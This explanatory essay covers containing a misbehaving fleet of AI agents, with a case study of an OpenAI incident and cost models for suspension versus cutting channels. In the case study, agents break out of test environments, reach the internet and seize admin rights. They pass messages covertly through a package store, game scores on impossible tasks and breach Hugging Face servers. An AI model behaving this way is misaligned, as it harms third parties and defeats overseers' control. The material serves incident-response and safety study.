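# Acting before the cause is known when a fleet of AI agents misbehaves: full suspension or targeted containment

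## What must operators decide before they know the cause?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call, such as a command line, a web browser or a payment service, and acts on the results. Companies run many copies of the same agent at once, and the copies sometimes misbehave together. Operators then have to decide how much to switch off, usually before anyone can explain the behaviour.

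Suppose a company has 1,000 copies of a coding agent working on its systems. One morning an alarm shows 20 of them deleting files that nobody asked them to delete, while the other 980 are still running. The log records each command, the agent that ran it and the time. All 20 agents could read and write to the same folder of working notes, and their tasks came from the same batch. One agent may have concluded that old archives were clutter and written that in the notes, which the other 19 then read and acted on. Or the batch may have contained a badly worded instruction that all 20 carried out independently. Both explanations fit the log because it doesn't record what each agent had read.

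### Two routes to the same failure

An *agent fleet* is a set of many running copies, or *instances*, of one AI model, or of closely related models, that act through tools. A *shared environment* is any store, service or channel, such as the notes folder, that several instances can read or write. *Contagion* is the spread of harmful behaviour from one instance to another, for example through that folder. A *common cause* is one trigger that sets off many instances independently, such as a bad update, a faulty task or a tendency left by training. *Diagnosis* means finding out whether the behaviour came from contagion, a common cause or both.

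*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates contagion with a simple, invented example from a factory. A forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and reads 10,500 units as 105,000. A purchasing agent then orders material for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory around the order, and a logistics agent books the lorries. Only the forecasting agent made a mistake of its own, while the others accepted what they received and built on it.

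In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, SaaStr. Reports blamed the use of one database for both development work and the live site, which is an example of a common cause. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the situation offline. An agent asked to fix a bug runs the tests, as any programmer would, and the tests run against the live data. Current models wiped the data in about half of the sessions. When the only change was to give the tests a temporary database, all 15 sessions left the data intact. No agent needed a message from another to make this mistake. Because about half the sessions in the original setup kept their data, a common cause need not affect every instance that meets it, and good behavior by most of the fleet is weak evidence against one.

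It is hard to say how often each route occurs in working fleets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that agents with the same underlying model or the same tools may fail together, but notes that evidence from deployed systems remains limited. The best evidence on contagion covers a single step. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) split contagion into communication, in which a harmful plan reaches another agent, and adoption, in which that agent acts on it. They tested adoption on four model set-ups in 20 scenarios. The agents did harm in 0 to 5% of cases on ordinary tasks, but in 40 to 95% when they inherited a half-finished harmful job and received only the word "Continue". The experimenters had prepared these jobs with a deliberately weakened model. An agent that almost never starts a harmful job may therefore readily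 continue one. However, the experimenters supplied the harmful material themselves and did not observe it spreading through a fleet unaided.

The two routes can also act together. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describes how agents separately looked for workarounds when they could not finish their tasks, and how agents then left one another notes on a shared software server.

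### Why the log rarely settles it

Social scientists have met the same difficulty with people. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) give the example of Ian, who jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey's example may have inspired him. The two may have become friends because they both enjoy thrills, which also leads them to jump off bridges. Or both may have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge when it collapsed in November 1940. Shalizi and Thomas prove that when people form ties because of unobserved traits that also shape their behaviour, observation alone cannot separate influence from similarity without strong extra assumptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that people with ties to each other also tend to share surroundings, which can affect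 them jointly.

Both problems are severe in an agent fleet. Its instances are nearly identical, and those that share a notes folder often share a task queue too. If the agents with access to the folder are the ones deleting files, the cause could be contagion through the folder or a faulty batch of tasks in the queue.

Unlike a sociologist, operators can keep a *provenance record*, a log of which instance read or used which output of which other instance. If the record showed that 12 of the 20 agents, say, never opened the notes, that would be strong evidence against the notes as the cause. It would prove less about the other eight, since an agent that read the advice might have deleted the files without it. A record also covers only the channels that somebody thought to log. Wu and colleagues found that a popular tool for running coding agents in separate software containers put two containers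 on one network by default, and they passed three test messages from one to the other. An operator who assumed that separate containers were isolated would have ruled out contagion too early.

Experiments are better at finding the cause. Wang and colleagues remove only the suspected element, rerun the agents and compare the rates of harm. But someone has to build both versions and run each many times, because an agent that deletes files in one run may not do so in the next. That takes time, and the operators have to decide what the fleet does in the meantime.

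### The four choices

Operators can keep everything running while they investigate. They can close a shared channel, in this case the notes folder, or stop the 20 flagged agents or a larger group that looks suspect. They can also order a *full suspension*, which stops every instance in the fleet whether or not it has misbehaved. Closing a channel and stopping a group of agents are both forms of *targeted containment*, which means stopping or restricting only some instances, channels, permissions or tasks.

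| Choice | Effect on contagion | Effect on a common cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep running and investigate | None | None |
| Cut a shared channel | Stops further spread through that channel; agents that have already taken up the behaviour go on | None |
| Stop the flagged agents or a suspect group | Stops those agents; unflagged carriers go on | Stops those agents; the trigger remains for the rest |
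| Suspend the whole fleet | Stops it while the suspension is complete | Stops it while the suspension is complete |

The bridge example explains the second row. As Shalizi and Thomas point out, restraining Joey tends to keep Ian off the edge if Ian copies Joey, but does nothing for Ian if there is no contagion. Likewise, if the fault lies in the batch of tasks, agents will keep reaching the bad instruction and obeying it after operators close the notes folder. The exception is a trigger that itself arrives through the folder, such as a faulty instruction file that a human saved there. Closing the folder then protects every agent that has not yet opened the file.

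Stopping the 20 flagged agents is the most natural response, but it leaves the most gaps because it covers only agents that have already acted. If the misbehavior spread by contagion, other agents may have read the advice but not yet used it, and the advice is still in the folder, where new agents can read it. If the misbehavior had a common cause, the instruction is still in the queue.

Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, measured the first of these gaps in a small smart-home system. A planning agent issued a device schedule with one corrupted entry, and a household assistant read it and began to send wrong commands to a lamp. When the alarm came before the assistant had read the schedule, rejecting the schedule at its source prevented every wrong command. When the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, the same measure let through 13 wrong commands per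 run, as many as doing nothing. Blocking commands to all devices protected the lamp, but it also stopped a separate automation agent that had never read the schedule and would otherwise have issued about ten correct commands. The *collateral cost* of a measure is the useful work lost when operators stop or restrict healthy instances.

Stopping a suspect group can close some of the gaps, but the operator has to guess the cause to decide which agents belong in it. If the behaviour spread through the notes, the right group is every agent that opened the folder. If this morning's batch of tasks was faulty, it is every agent with a task from that batch. An operator who cannot choose between them can stop both groups, but if most agents belong to one or the other, this comes close to stopping the whole fleet.

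The main attraction of full suspension is that it needs no such bet. Its weakness is that it may be incomplete. The harm can resume if a scheduler starts fresh instances an hour later, if a group on another server was forgotten, or if a deletion is already waiting in a queue. Suspension also protects only while it lasts, because the notes and the faulty instruction are still there when the agents come back.

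### Stopping, finding and repairing

Stopping the harm, finding its cause and repairing that cause are separate jobs that are often confused. Operators who confuse them may delay a shutdown because they don't yet know what is wrong, or assume the problem is fixed because the harm stopped after the shutdown.

Operators can stop an agent's action before they know its cause. To delete a file, an agent must be running, have permission to delete, and be able to reach the file. Removing any one of these prevents the deletion, whether the agent was following a bad instruction or advice a colleague left in the notes. A repair, however, has to address the cause, so rewriting the instruction will not help if the agents were acting on the advice.

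Engineers who run large computer systems have long put containing the damage before finding its cause. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in Google's handbook for these engineers, tells them to resist the instinct to look for the root cause first in a major outage. It compares them to novice pilots, who learn to fly the aeroplane before they troubleshoot. In an example close to the case of the deleted files, it says that if a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery, freezing the system may be better than letting it continue. Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents also gives containment priority over investigation, but recommends doing both at once. It allows about an hour for measures that reduce active harm, a further day for broader measures, and as long as necessary for a fix at the source.

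Papers on AI agents also separate containment from fixing the underlying problem. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), containment means arresting the incident. An AI system may survive in a contained state, and neutralising the threat is a later step. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends containing an agent by revoking its credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic and freezing its queues, and preserving evidence by taking snapshots of its working environment and memory. The snapshots matter because a careless stop can destroy evidence needed for a diagnosis. Finding and closing the route by which the trouble came in is a separate item later in the survey's list of recommendations.

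This shows that operators need not know the cause before stopping something, but it doesn't justify stopping everything. A full suspension ends the deletions under either explanation, so operators can't learn from it which one is true. They can learn more by closing the notes folder and watching fresh agents. If the deletions continue, the folder was at most part of the problem. If they stop, contagion becomes more likely, though a faulty batch may have run out instead.

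### Two ways to be wrong

Operators could make either of two errors. The first is to stop the whole fleet when it needed only a small repair. Suppose a faulty instruction went to only 20 of 1,000 agents, all 20 have already carried it out, and correcting one line would have been enough. Stopping the fleet would then idle 980 healthy agents unnecessarily. The second error is to leave the fleet running when they should have stopped it, in which case 300 agents might be deleting files by the afternoon.

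These errors cause different losses. A needless suspension mainly loses the work that the healthy agents would have done. That loss grows at a fairly steady rate, and operators can end it at any time by switching the fleet back on. They have less control over the loss from a fleet left running. Deleted files may have no backup. Under contagion, each affected agent can affect several more, so an hour's delay later on may do far more damage than an hour's delay at the start. In the factory example of Reid and colleagues, the managers notice the problem only after the company has committed millions to material it does not need and to contracts it cannot fulfil.

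Stopping the whole fleet first can be the wrong choice. Microsoft's guidance says that unnecessary escalation does little harm while late escalation can do a great deal, but escalation there means raising the alarm, and waking a manager for nothing is much less disruptive than halting 1,000 agents for nothing. For some fleets, a needless suspension can do more harm than a late one. If the agents dispatch ambulances or balance a power grid, suspending them can do damage that no restart will undo, while a few deleted files may be restored from backup within minutes. Which error an operator should fear more depends on how fast the harm grows, how much of it is reversible and what the healthy agents were doing. Setting a threshold for suspension requires a numerical estimate of each.

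## What happened when OpenAI contained narrowly first and broadly later?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment without internet access, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so the scores would reflect the models' full ability. Most of the agents that later caused harm ran on an unreleased internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent.

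The agents were less isolated than they were meant to be. They all installed software through Artifactory, a service that stores and distributes software packages, and many of them shared a login. OpenAI reports that in May an agent stuck on a training task with a missing file left a note there asking whether anyone had it. Others found such notes and added their own, using the package store as a message board. By May 26 agents had also reached the internet through Artifactory, and around that time an internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access.

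### June 27: the run continues

On June 27 a security monitor flagged scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe things, so the scanning may have looked like a slightly messy part of the test. The responders probably also underestimated how far the agents had got. A day earlier, agents had gained administrator rights on Artifactory and created their own accounts, but the first mention of anyone at OpenAI finding such an account is from July 5. On June 29, two days after the decision to carry on, the agents became able to run their own commands on the service.

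### July 5 to 7: a repair and a restart

Late on July 4 the agents' heavy traffic brought Artifactory down. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By the early hours of July 6 they had a rebuilt version running. They had also removed the shared login from new work, blocked the paths the agents had exploited, and limited the kinds of request an agent could make.

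Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI also held back a number of evaluations while it investigated. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' records.

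On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, an early sign that the repair had worked. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. It let its cyber evaluations resume on July 7.

However, the problem it had fixed was a software flaw. OpenAI admits that its incident response leaders did not know then that the message board existed or why the agents' communication mattered. The June 27 responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but the people deciding on the restart did not have this information, which was the most useful clue to the agents' behaviour.

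### July 8 to 13: the board returns

After the restart, OpenAI's researchers launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. The earliest that Wijk and colleagues studied began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. About three hours later, at 00:06 on July 8, an agent reached a public website. That day agents also began leaving messages on Artifactory again, this time mainly in folder names rather than in files.

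On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face logins that their owners had exposed online, and it posted them on the board. Early on July 11 the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal confidential data. Other agents did the same, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. By OpenAI's count, agents ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first server to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

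OpenAI did not detect any of this while it was happening. The attack first slowed by accident at about 01:30 on July 12, when a large share of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but do not know which. The remaining agents copied Hugging Face's source code early on July 13, and Hugging Face locked them out later that day.

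This is the closest the incident comes to a test of removing the coordinators. Their removal weakened the attack but did not end it. The weakening is hard to attribute entirely to their removal, because the agents had found little at Hugging Face that helped them with their tests and some were losing interest.

### July 19 to 29: the stops widen

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitor at OpenAI raised an alert about odd account activity in OpenAI's research systems. Responders began to stop the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took control of a machine underneath their environment.

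When the first stops began, the responders knew that an ExploitGym run was attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, but they did not yet know about the link to Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the discovery from a talk OpenAI gave in August. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen logins it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. From then on, OpenAI kept widening the stops.

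| Date | What OpenAI stopped | Route the measure bears on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 19 | ExploitGym runs in progress | Common cause: the tasks |
| July 20 | All new ExploitGym runs | Common cause: the tasks |
| July 20 | 311 stores used for messages; then all agent access to Artifactory in that environment | Contagion |
| By July 23 | All work reported to involve the internal research model's family | Both, for these models |
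| July 25 | All training and use of the internal research model and models derived from it | Both, for these models |
| July 29 | One more version from the same family, found late | Both, for this version |

The last column is an interpretation, since OpenAI does not sort its measures by cause, but it suggests why the later stops were safer. By July 25 OpenAI had removed the test, the channel and the model, so it no longer mattered much which of them had caused the problem. The stops also led to less lost work than they would in a fleet with customers, because only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the internal research model.

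The dates in the table also show how hard it is to complete a suspension. The model family was reportedly shut down by July 23, yet OpenAI stopped training and use of the main model on July 25 and found another version on July 29. OpenAI does not explain what was still running in between. The suspension did not cover every model involved. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public with more safeguards than the test agents had. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in use, and Wijk and colleagues relied on it to analyse the incident.

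### What the agents had in common

The strongest evidence for a common cause comes from the test, ExploitGym. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 (22%) of its 898 tasks. Yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, and the other 700 made up 7%. Given the sizes of the two groups, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one.

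This number follows from how agents responded to impossible tasks. An agent could not complete such a task in the intended way, but the internal research model rarely gave up. It looked for other ways to get a passing score, and Artifactory was one of the few things it could reach. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to end up on the board.

Training had also pushed every copy of the model in this direction. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that agents had increasingly probed parts of their environment unrelated to the task, and that some had earned rewards for it. One agent, asked to rebuild a program without seeing the original, found a way to copy the original and received full credit. During the training run that OpenAI examined, agents did not send each other unauthorised messages more often, but serious cases, such as sharing data they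 should not have, rose sharply. Because all the copies run on the same trained model, a habit that one rewarded attempt reinforces can appear in thousands of agents that have never communicated with each other.

Some agents behaved alike without any contact. On July 9, two agents separately broke out of the same layer of their test environment. Wijk and colleagues found that July's main message board was also invented independently of an earlier one. An agent that didn't know about the board already in use noticed that it could create folders on Artifactory, realised that others could read the folder names, and asked for help.

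The evidence on training is weaker than the evidence on tasks. It comes from OpenAI's review of its own records after the incident, by reviewers who knew what they were looking for. Nobody has trained a second version of the model without the faulty rewards to see whether its agents would have stayed within bounds.

### What passed between the agents

A common cause explains why many agents wanted to cheat, but not why so many attacked the same company on the same day. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The board had 53 agents posting three hours after the first message and 76 after six hours.

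The timing on July 11 is particularly hard to explain without contagion. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved in the Hugging Face effort when one of them confirmed that it could read data from the company's server. Within hours, the share rose above 90%. These agents had different tasks and had started at different times, but the news on the board was a change they all had in common.

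The figure of over 90% refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, so it leaves out later arrivals. Some of the 533 may have joined only briefly before turning to something else.

Other traces of influence between agents are more direct. Agents used logins that one agent had found and methods that another had worked out. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. The influence could also outlast the agents that started it, without any conversation between them and later agents. According to OpenAI, on July 19 agents running on a different internal model found security keys and code that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access.

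Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, based on the agents' own reasoning. An agent could have several motives. Ninety-seven wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked or to get at it directly, and 89 were looking for solutions or for records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were following a direct assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents or return a favour. This suggests that the two routes worked together, with most agents bringing a motive from their own task and finding a target and the means to reach it on the board. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

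The shared logins prove that contagion occurred, but nobody can calculate from these records how many of the 700 agents would have attacked a company on their own, because there is no proper comparison group. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts that the investigators read by searching for the board's address, so agents that never found it are largely missing. The agents on the board were also not a random sample of the fleet. Impossible tasks led them there, and the same tasks gave them a reason to attack.

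Another reason for caution is that Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, because the records were so long. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

### Did the July repair leave the shared drive in place?

It is about half right to say that in early July OpenAI closed one channel and left the shared drive open, so the agents carried on.

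Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory on July 6 and attests that this erased all the messages on the earlier board. If so, the agents launched on July 7 could not have resumed the June agents' conversation there. However, OpenAI's list of events also includes messages between agents on a second copy of Artifactory on June 17, and the company does not make clear whether it replaced that copy too.

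All the agents could still reach and write to one service, where they could see traces of one another. An agent needed only the minimal permissions for installing software to post on the new board, so removing the shared login and repairing the old flaw did not prevent it. The agents needed some way to install software, and as long as they all used the same one, they could communicate through it.

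It is unclear whether OpenAI was targeting the channel. Fortune (2026) describes the early-July response as an attempt to remove the agents' ability to post messages, which the agents got around. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later admission that its response leaders did not know about the board. Perhaps more junior staff knew about it, or the messages may have disappeared only because the server they were on was replaced. The second explanation would fit with what happened on July 8, when no one appears to have been watching for a new board.

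OpenAI repaired and emptied the drive but kept it in use. It also retained the impossible tasks and the model that kept attempting them.

Erasing the notes may also have failed because training had already taught the agents to use a board. OpenAI points out that the agents that built the new board had been trained while the old one was in use. Willison dates the start of that training to June 11 and notes that the model could benefit from messages left by earlier models. If training rewarded agents for using the board, behaviour that had first spread through messages became part of the model, and deleting the notes could not have removed it. The contagion of May and June would then have become a common cause by July. This is an inference, and testing it would require training the model again without the board.

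### What a full stop would have changed

None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face appears to have been running on June 27 or July 5. The attack came from ExploitGym runs that OpenAI launched after it let the tests resume on July 7. Stopping the whole fleet on either earlier date could therefore have prevented the attack only by delaying the restart or changing what OpenAI restarted.

A full suspension on June 27 would still have helped. It would have halted agents that had held administrator rights for only a day, and would probably have prevented their further takeover of Artifactory on June 29 and the outage of July 4. It might also have shortened the time the internal research model spent training alongside the message board, if the suspension covered training as well as tests. Stopping only the run that set off the alert would have achieved less, because the unauthorised accounts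 would still have existed and agents in other runs could still have read the board. Neither measure would have undone the internet access of May or made the impossible tasks solvable.

The main benefit of stopping the fleet on June 27 might have been organisational. The responders already knew about the board that day. If they had stopped it, somebody would have had to approve the fleet's restart, and would have had reason to ask what the agents had been writing to each other. But this is speculation, given how poorly knowledge of the board spread through the company in the following week.

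In the July 5 case, OpenAI paused cyber evaluations for roughly two days, then restarted them with the same test, the same model and a rebuilt version of the same shared service. Agents were back on the internet within hours. A wider suspension of the same length, followed by the same repairs, would probably have ended the same way. To prevent the attack, the suspension would have had to last until OpenAI removed the unsolvable tasks, took Artifactory away from the agents or shut down the model. OpenAI eventually did the last two and also blocked the test altogether.

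On July 19, by contrast, the harmful agents were running when the alert came. OpenAI lists the theft of the 956 secrets at 14:43 UTC, two hours and forty minutes after the alert. Responders would probably have prevented it if they had stopped every ExploitGym run within two hours. They could have done this without knowing whether the agents were responding to messages or to impossible tasks.

OpenAI claims it would now catch such an incident much earlier. It has since expanded a system that monitors the reasoning its models write down as they work. The company says that if this system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No outsider has verified this. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to leave the effectiveness of its safeguards out of their investigation, and did not see the company's report before publication.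 OpenAI has not published the test behind the claim or the system's false alarm rate. It is also easier to build a monitor that detects a particular incident once its developers have studied that incident.

Even if the claim is true, the alert could have come late. The first known leak of data from Hugging Face's servers was at 04:38 UTC on July 11, so an alert a little over a day earlier would have reached staff early on July 10, when agents had been getting onto the internet for two days. Staff would still have had time to stop the agents before the leak, since the responders on July 19 needed five and a half hours. But someone would have had to decide to stop them, and on June 27 the on-call staff received an alert, correctly identified the message board and let the run continue.

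## When does suspending everything cost less than waiting or cutting one channel?

The on-call staff on June 27 had to choose without knowing what the agents would do next. A responder in that position can still estimate what each option would cost if the misbehavior were spreading by contagion, and what it would cost if it had a common cause. An option's *expected cost* is the average of those two estimates, weighted by how likely each explanation seems. The option with the lowest expected cost is the best bet.

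### One fleet, two possible causes

This example again uses a company with 1,000 agents, now with costs added. All the figures are invented. An alarm has flagged 20 agents, and each misbehaving agent does $500 of harm an hour. Suspending the fleet loses $40 of work per agent per hour, or $40,000 an hour. Cutting the shared channel slows every agent a little and costs $5 per agent per hour, or $5,000 an hour. Whatever the fault's cause, engineers will have repaired it four hours after the alarm.

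If the cause is contagion, only the 20 flagged agents are affected so far, but their number doubles every hour until someone cuts the channel or suspends the fleet. If the agents share a common cause, a bad instruction has reached 100 of them, the alarm has flagged only 20, and all 100 misbehave until the repair.

Doing nothing under a common cause costs 100 agents × 4 hours × $500, or $200,000. Under contagion, the number of misbehaving agents grows continuously from 20 to 320, doubling every hour. The total over four hours is 20 × (2⁴ − 1) ÷ ln 2, or about 433 agent-hours, which costs about $216,000.

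Cutting the channel costs $20,000 over four hours. Under contagion, the cut holds the number of misbehaving agents at 20, and they do another $40,000 of harm, for a total of $60,000. Under a common cause, the cut has no effect, so the company pays for it on top of the full $200,000 of harm, for a total of $220,000. Suspension costs $160,000 in either case.

| Choice | Contagion | Common cause | Expected cost at even odds |
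| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep running | $216,000 | $200,000 | $208,000 |
| Cut the channel | $60,000 | $220,000 | $140,000 |
| Suspend the fleet | $160,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |

With these prices, doing nothing for four hours is always worse than suspending everything. Whether to suspend everything or cut only one channel depends on how likely contagion is.

An operator would probably also stop the 20 flagged agents while cutting the channel. Doing both costs about $23,000 under contagion and $183,000 under a common cause, so it is cheaper than suspension over a much wider range than cutting the channel alone. This holds only if the alarm has caught every carrier, so the calculations below assume the operator only cuts the channel.

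### The probability at which the answer changes

Doctors face a similar choice when they don't know whether a patient has a disease and the treatment carries risks. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derive two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the higher one, and test first only in between.

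The simplest version leaves the test out. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set it out with two quantities. *B* is how much better off a sick patient is with the treatment than without it. *H* is how much worse off a healthy patient is with the treatment than without it. If *p* is the probability of disease, treatment is worthwhile when *p* × *B* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *H*. The two sides are equal at

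*p* = *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

For the fleet, the disease is contagion and the treatment is cutting the channel instead of suspending everything. If the cause is contagion, cutting costs $60,000 and suspending costs $160,000, so *B* is $100,000. If it is a common cause, cutting costs $220,000 and suspending still costs $160,000, so *H* is $60,000. The threshold is 60,000 ÷ (100,000 + 60,000), or 0.375. An operator should cut the channel if they think the probability of contagion is above 0.375, and suspend if they think it is lower.

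The same break-even point can be expressed as a number of agents, which may be easier to use during a night-time incident. After a cut, *n* misbehaving agents cost $500 × *n* + $5,000 an hour, while a suspension costs $40,000. These are equal when *n* is 70. Suspension is therefore the cheaper choice only if the operator expects more than 70 agents to keep misbehaving after the channel is closed. The 20 agents that the alarm caught are too few to justify a suspension, so the case for one depends on how many others the alarm may have missed.

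Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that when a disease is defined by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, a doctor who uses the threshold formula counts that outcome twice. An operator could easily make the same mistake by treating heavy damage as proof of contagion and then counting the damage again as a harm from contagion. The operator needs separate evidence to estimate the route, such as which agents opened the shared folder.

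### What an hour of testing is worth

Before running a test, an operator can work out the most that any test could be worth. In "Information Value Theory" (1966, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's 1984 *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*), Howard finds this limit by imagining a clairvoyant who reveals the unknown fact at once, since no real test can be worth more than that.

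If contagion and a common cause are equally likely, an operator who doesn't know the cause cuts the channel, at an expected cost of $140,000. An operator who knows the cause cuts the channel if it is contagion ($60,000) and suspends the whole fleet if it is a common cause ($160,000), for an average of $110,000. Knowing the cause immediately is therefore worth $30,000. That value peaks at $37,500 when the probability of contagion is 0.375, because cutting the channel and suspending the fleet then have the same expected cost.

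Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract, unsure of both its costs and its rivals' lowest bid. The range of the rival bid is only twice as wide as the range of the costs, yet learning the rival bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can do far more with that knowledge. Something similar happens in the fleet. Suppose the harm per agent-hour is equally likely to be $400 or $600. At even odds on the cause, the operator should cut one channel in the first case and, narrowly, suspend everything in the second. Finding out which figure is right would save only $2,000 on average, so an operator with one engineer to spare should have her look for the cause first and estimate the harm later.

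Suppose a real test takes one hour and reveals the cause with certainty. The operator then cuts the channel, or keeps it cut, if the test finds contagion, and suspends the whole fleet if it finds a common cause. The operator also has to choose what the fleet does during the test. In each sum below, the first figure is the cost during the test and the second is the cost from the end of the test until the repair.

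| While the test runs | Contagion | Common cause | Expected cost at even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut the channel | $15,000 + $45,000 = $60,000 | $55,000 + $120,000 = $175,000 | $117,500 |
| Suspend the fleet | $40,000 + $45,000 = $85,000 | $40,000 + $120,000 = $160,000 | $122,500 |
| No containment | $14,400 + $75,000 = $89,400 | $50,000 + $120,000 = $170,000 | $129,700 |
| Suspend, if the test then takes two hours | $80,000 + $30,000 = $110,000 | $80,000 + $80,000 = $160,000 | $135,000 |

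Without containment, the contagion spreads to 40 agents by the end of the hour, so cutting the channel later costs $75,000 instead of $45,000.

Every row costs less than the $140,000 that the operator would expect to pay by cutting the channel and never testing. Containing while testing is better than testing alone, though the differences between the first three rows are small compared with the uncertainty in the prices. The last row matters more because suspension may well slow the test, since stopped agents give the engineers nothing new to watch. If suspension doubles the test time to two hours, most of the test's value is lost, and the threshold above which cutting first beats suspending first falls from 0.375 to about 0.23.

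A free and infallible test is always worth running. Pauker and Kassirer's three zones apply again once the test costs money. If it takes $15,000 of engineers' time, an operator should suspend the fleet without testing when the probability of contagion is below 0.2, cut the channel without testing when it is above about 0.67, and run the test in between, where it is worth its cost.

The test may also be wrong. Suppose it is right 80% of the time under either cause. At even odds, cutting the channel while testing then costs $129,500, so the test saves $10,500, compared with $22,500 for a perfect test. If it is right less than 62.5% of the time, it saves nothing, because even a result pointing to a common cause would leave the probability of contagion above 0.375, and the operator would still keep the channel cut.

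Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the clinical rule's original thresholds assume a test gives a yes-or-no result with fixed error rates, while many tests return a number, and the best cut-off depends on what the doctor believed beforehand. Ignoring this dependence leads to too little testing. A test on a fleet would often return a number too, such as the share of flagged agents that had opened the shared notes. An operator who already had good reason to suspect a common cause should require a higher share before concluding that the cause was contagion.

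### When an hour's delay is expensive

If the agents' misbehavior has a common cause, the 100 agents do $50,000 of harm an hour and suspending them costs $40,000 an hour, so each hour of delay loses $10,000. Waiting half an hour for a manager to call back loses $5,000, which may be worth paying for a second opinion.

Contagion starts more cheaply and gets worse.

| Hour without containment | Harm under contagion | Harm under a common cause | Cost of suspension |
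| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $14,400 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Second | $28,900 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Third | $57,700 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Fourth | $115,400 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Fifth | $230,800 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Sixth | $437,700 | $50,000 | $40,000 |

During the first two hours, contagion does less than half as much damage as the common cause, so an operator who judged by the damage so far would worry least when a $5,000 cut does the most good. Cutting the channel an hour late raises the four-hour cost from $60,000 to about $89,000. Only $14,400 of that total is harm during the hour of delay. Most of the increase comes later, because the late cut holds the number of misbehaving agents at 40 until the repair, twice as many as if the channel had been cut on time.

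The longer the repair takes, the more that lost hour costs. With contagion and a six-hour repair, cutting the channel at once costs $90,000, cutting it an hour late costs about $139,000, and suspension costs $240,000. Doing nothing costs about $885,000, because the doubling stops once all 1,000 agents are affected. Six hours of unchecked doubling would cost about $909,000, but would require 1,280 misbehaving agents.

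The longer repair is a reason to contain the fleet quickly, but it does not strengthen the case for suspension over the cut. The cut costs $90,000 under contagion and $330,000 under a common cause, and the threshold is still 0.375, because both measures hold the harm at a constant hourly rate.

If the repair is fast, the best response to contagion may be not to contain it. When the operators are sure of the cause, leaving the fleet alone causes less loss than cutting the channel if the repair takes less than about 66 minutes. It causes less loss than suspending the fleet if the repair takes less than about three hours and 20 minutes.

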